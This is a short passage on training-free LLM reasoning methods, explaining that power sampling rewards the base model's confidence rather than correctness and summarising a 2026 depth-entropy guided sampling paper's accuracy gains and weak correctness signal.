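These problems arise because likelihood measures the base model's confidence, not correctness. In Ji and colleagues' toy example, π_α would still plan 55% of the time even if planning led to the wrong answer with probability 0.95. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (Meng, Xie and Chen, 2026) adds a second term to the reward, based on how deep in the network's layers the prediction for each token becomes certain. With the same Metropolis–Hastings procedure, this raised accuracy over plain power sampling in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, by a median of about four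 points. The added signal, however, is barely better than chance at telling correct responses from incorrect ones.
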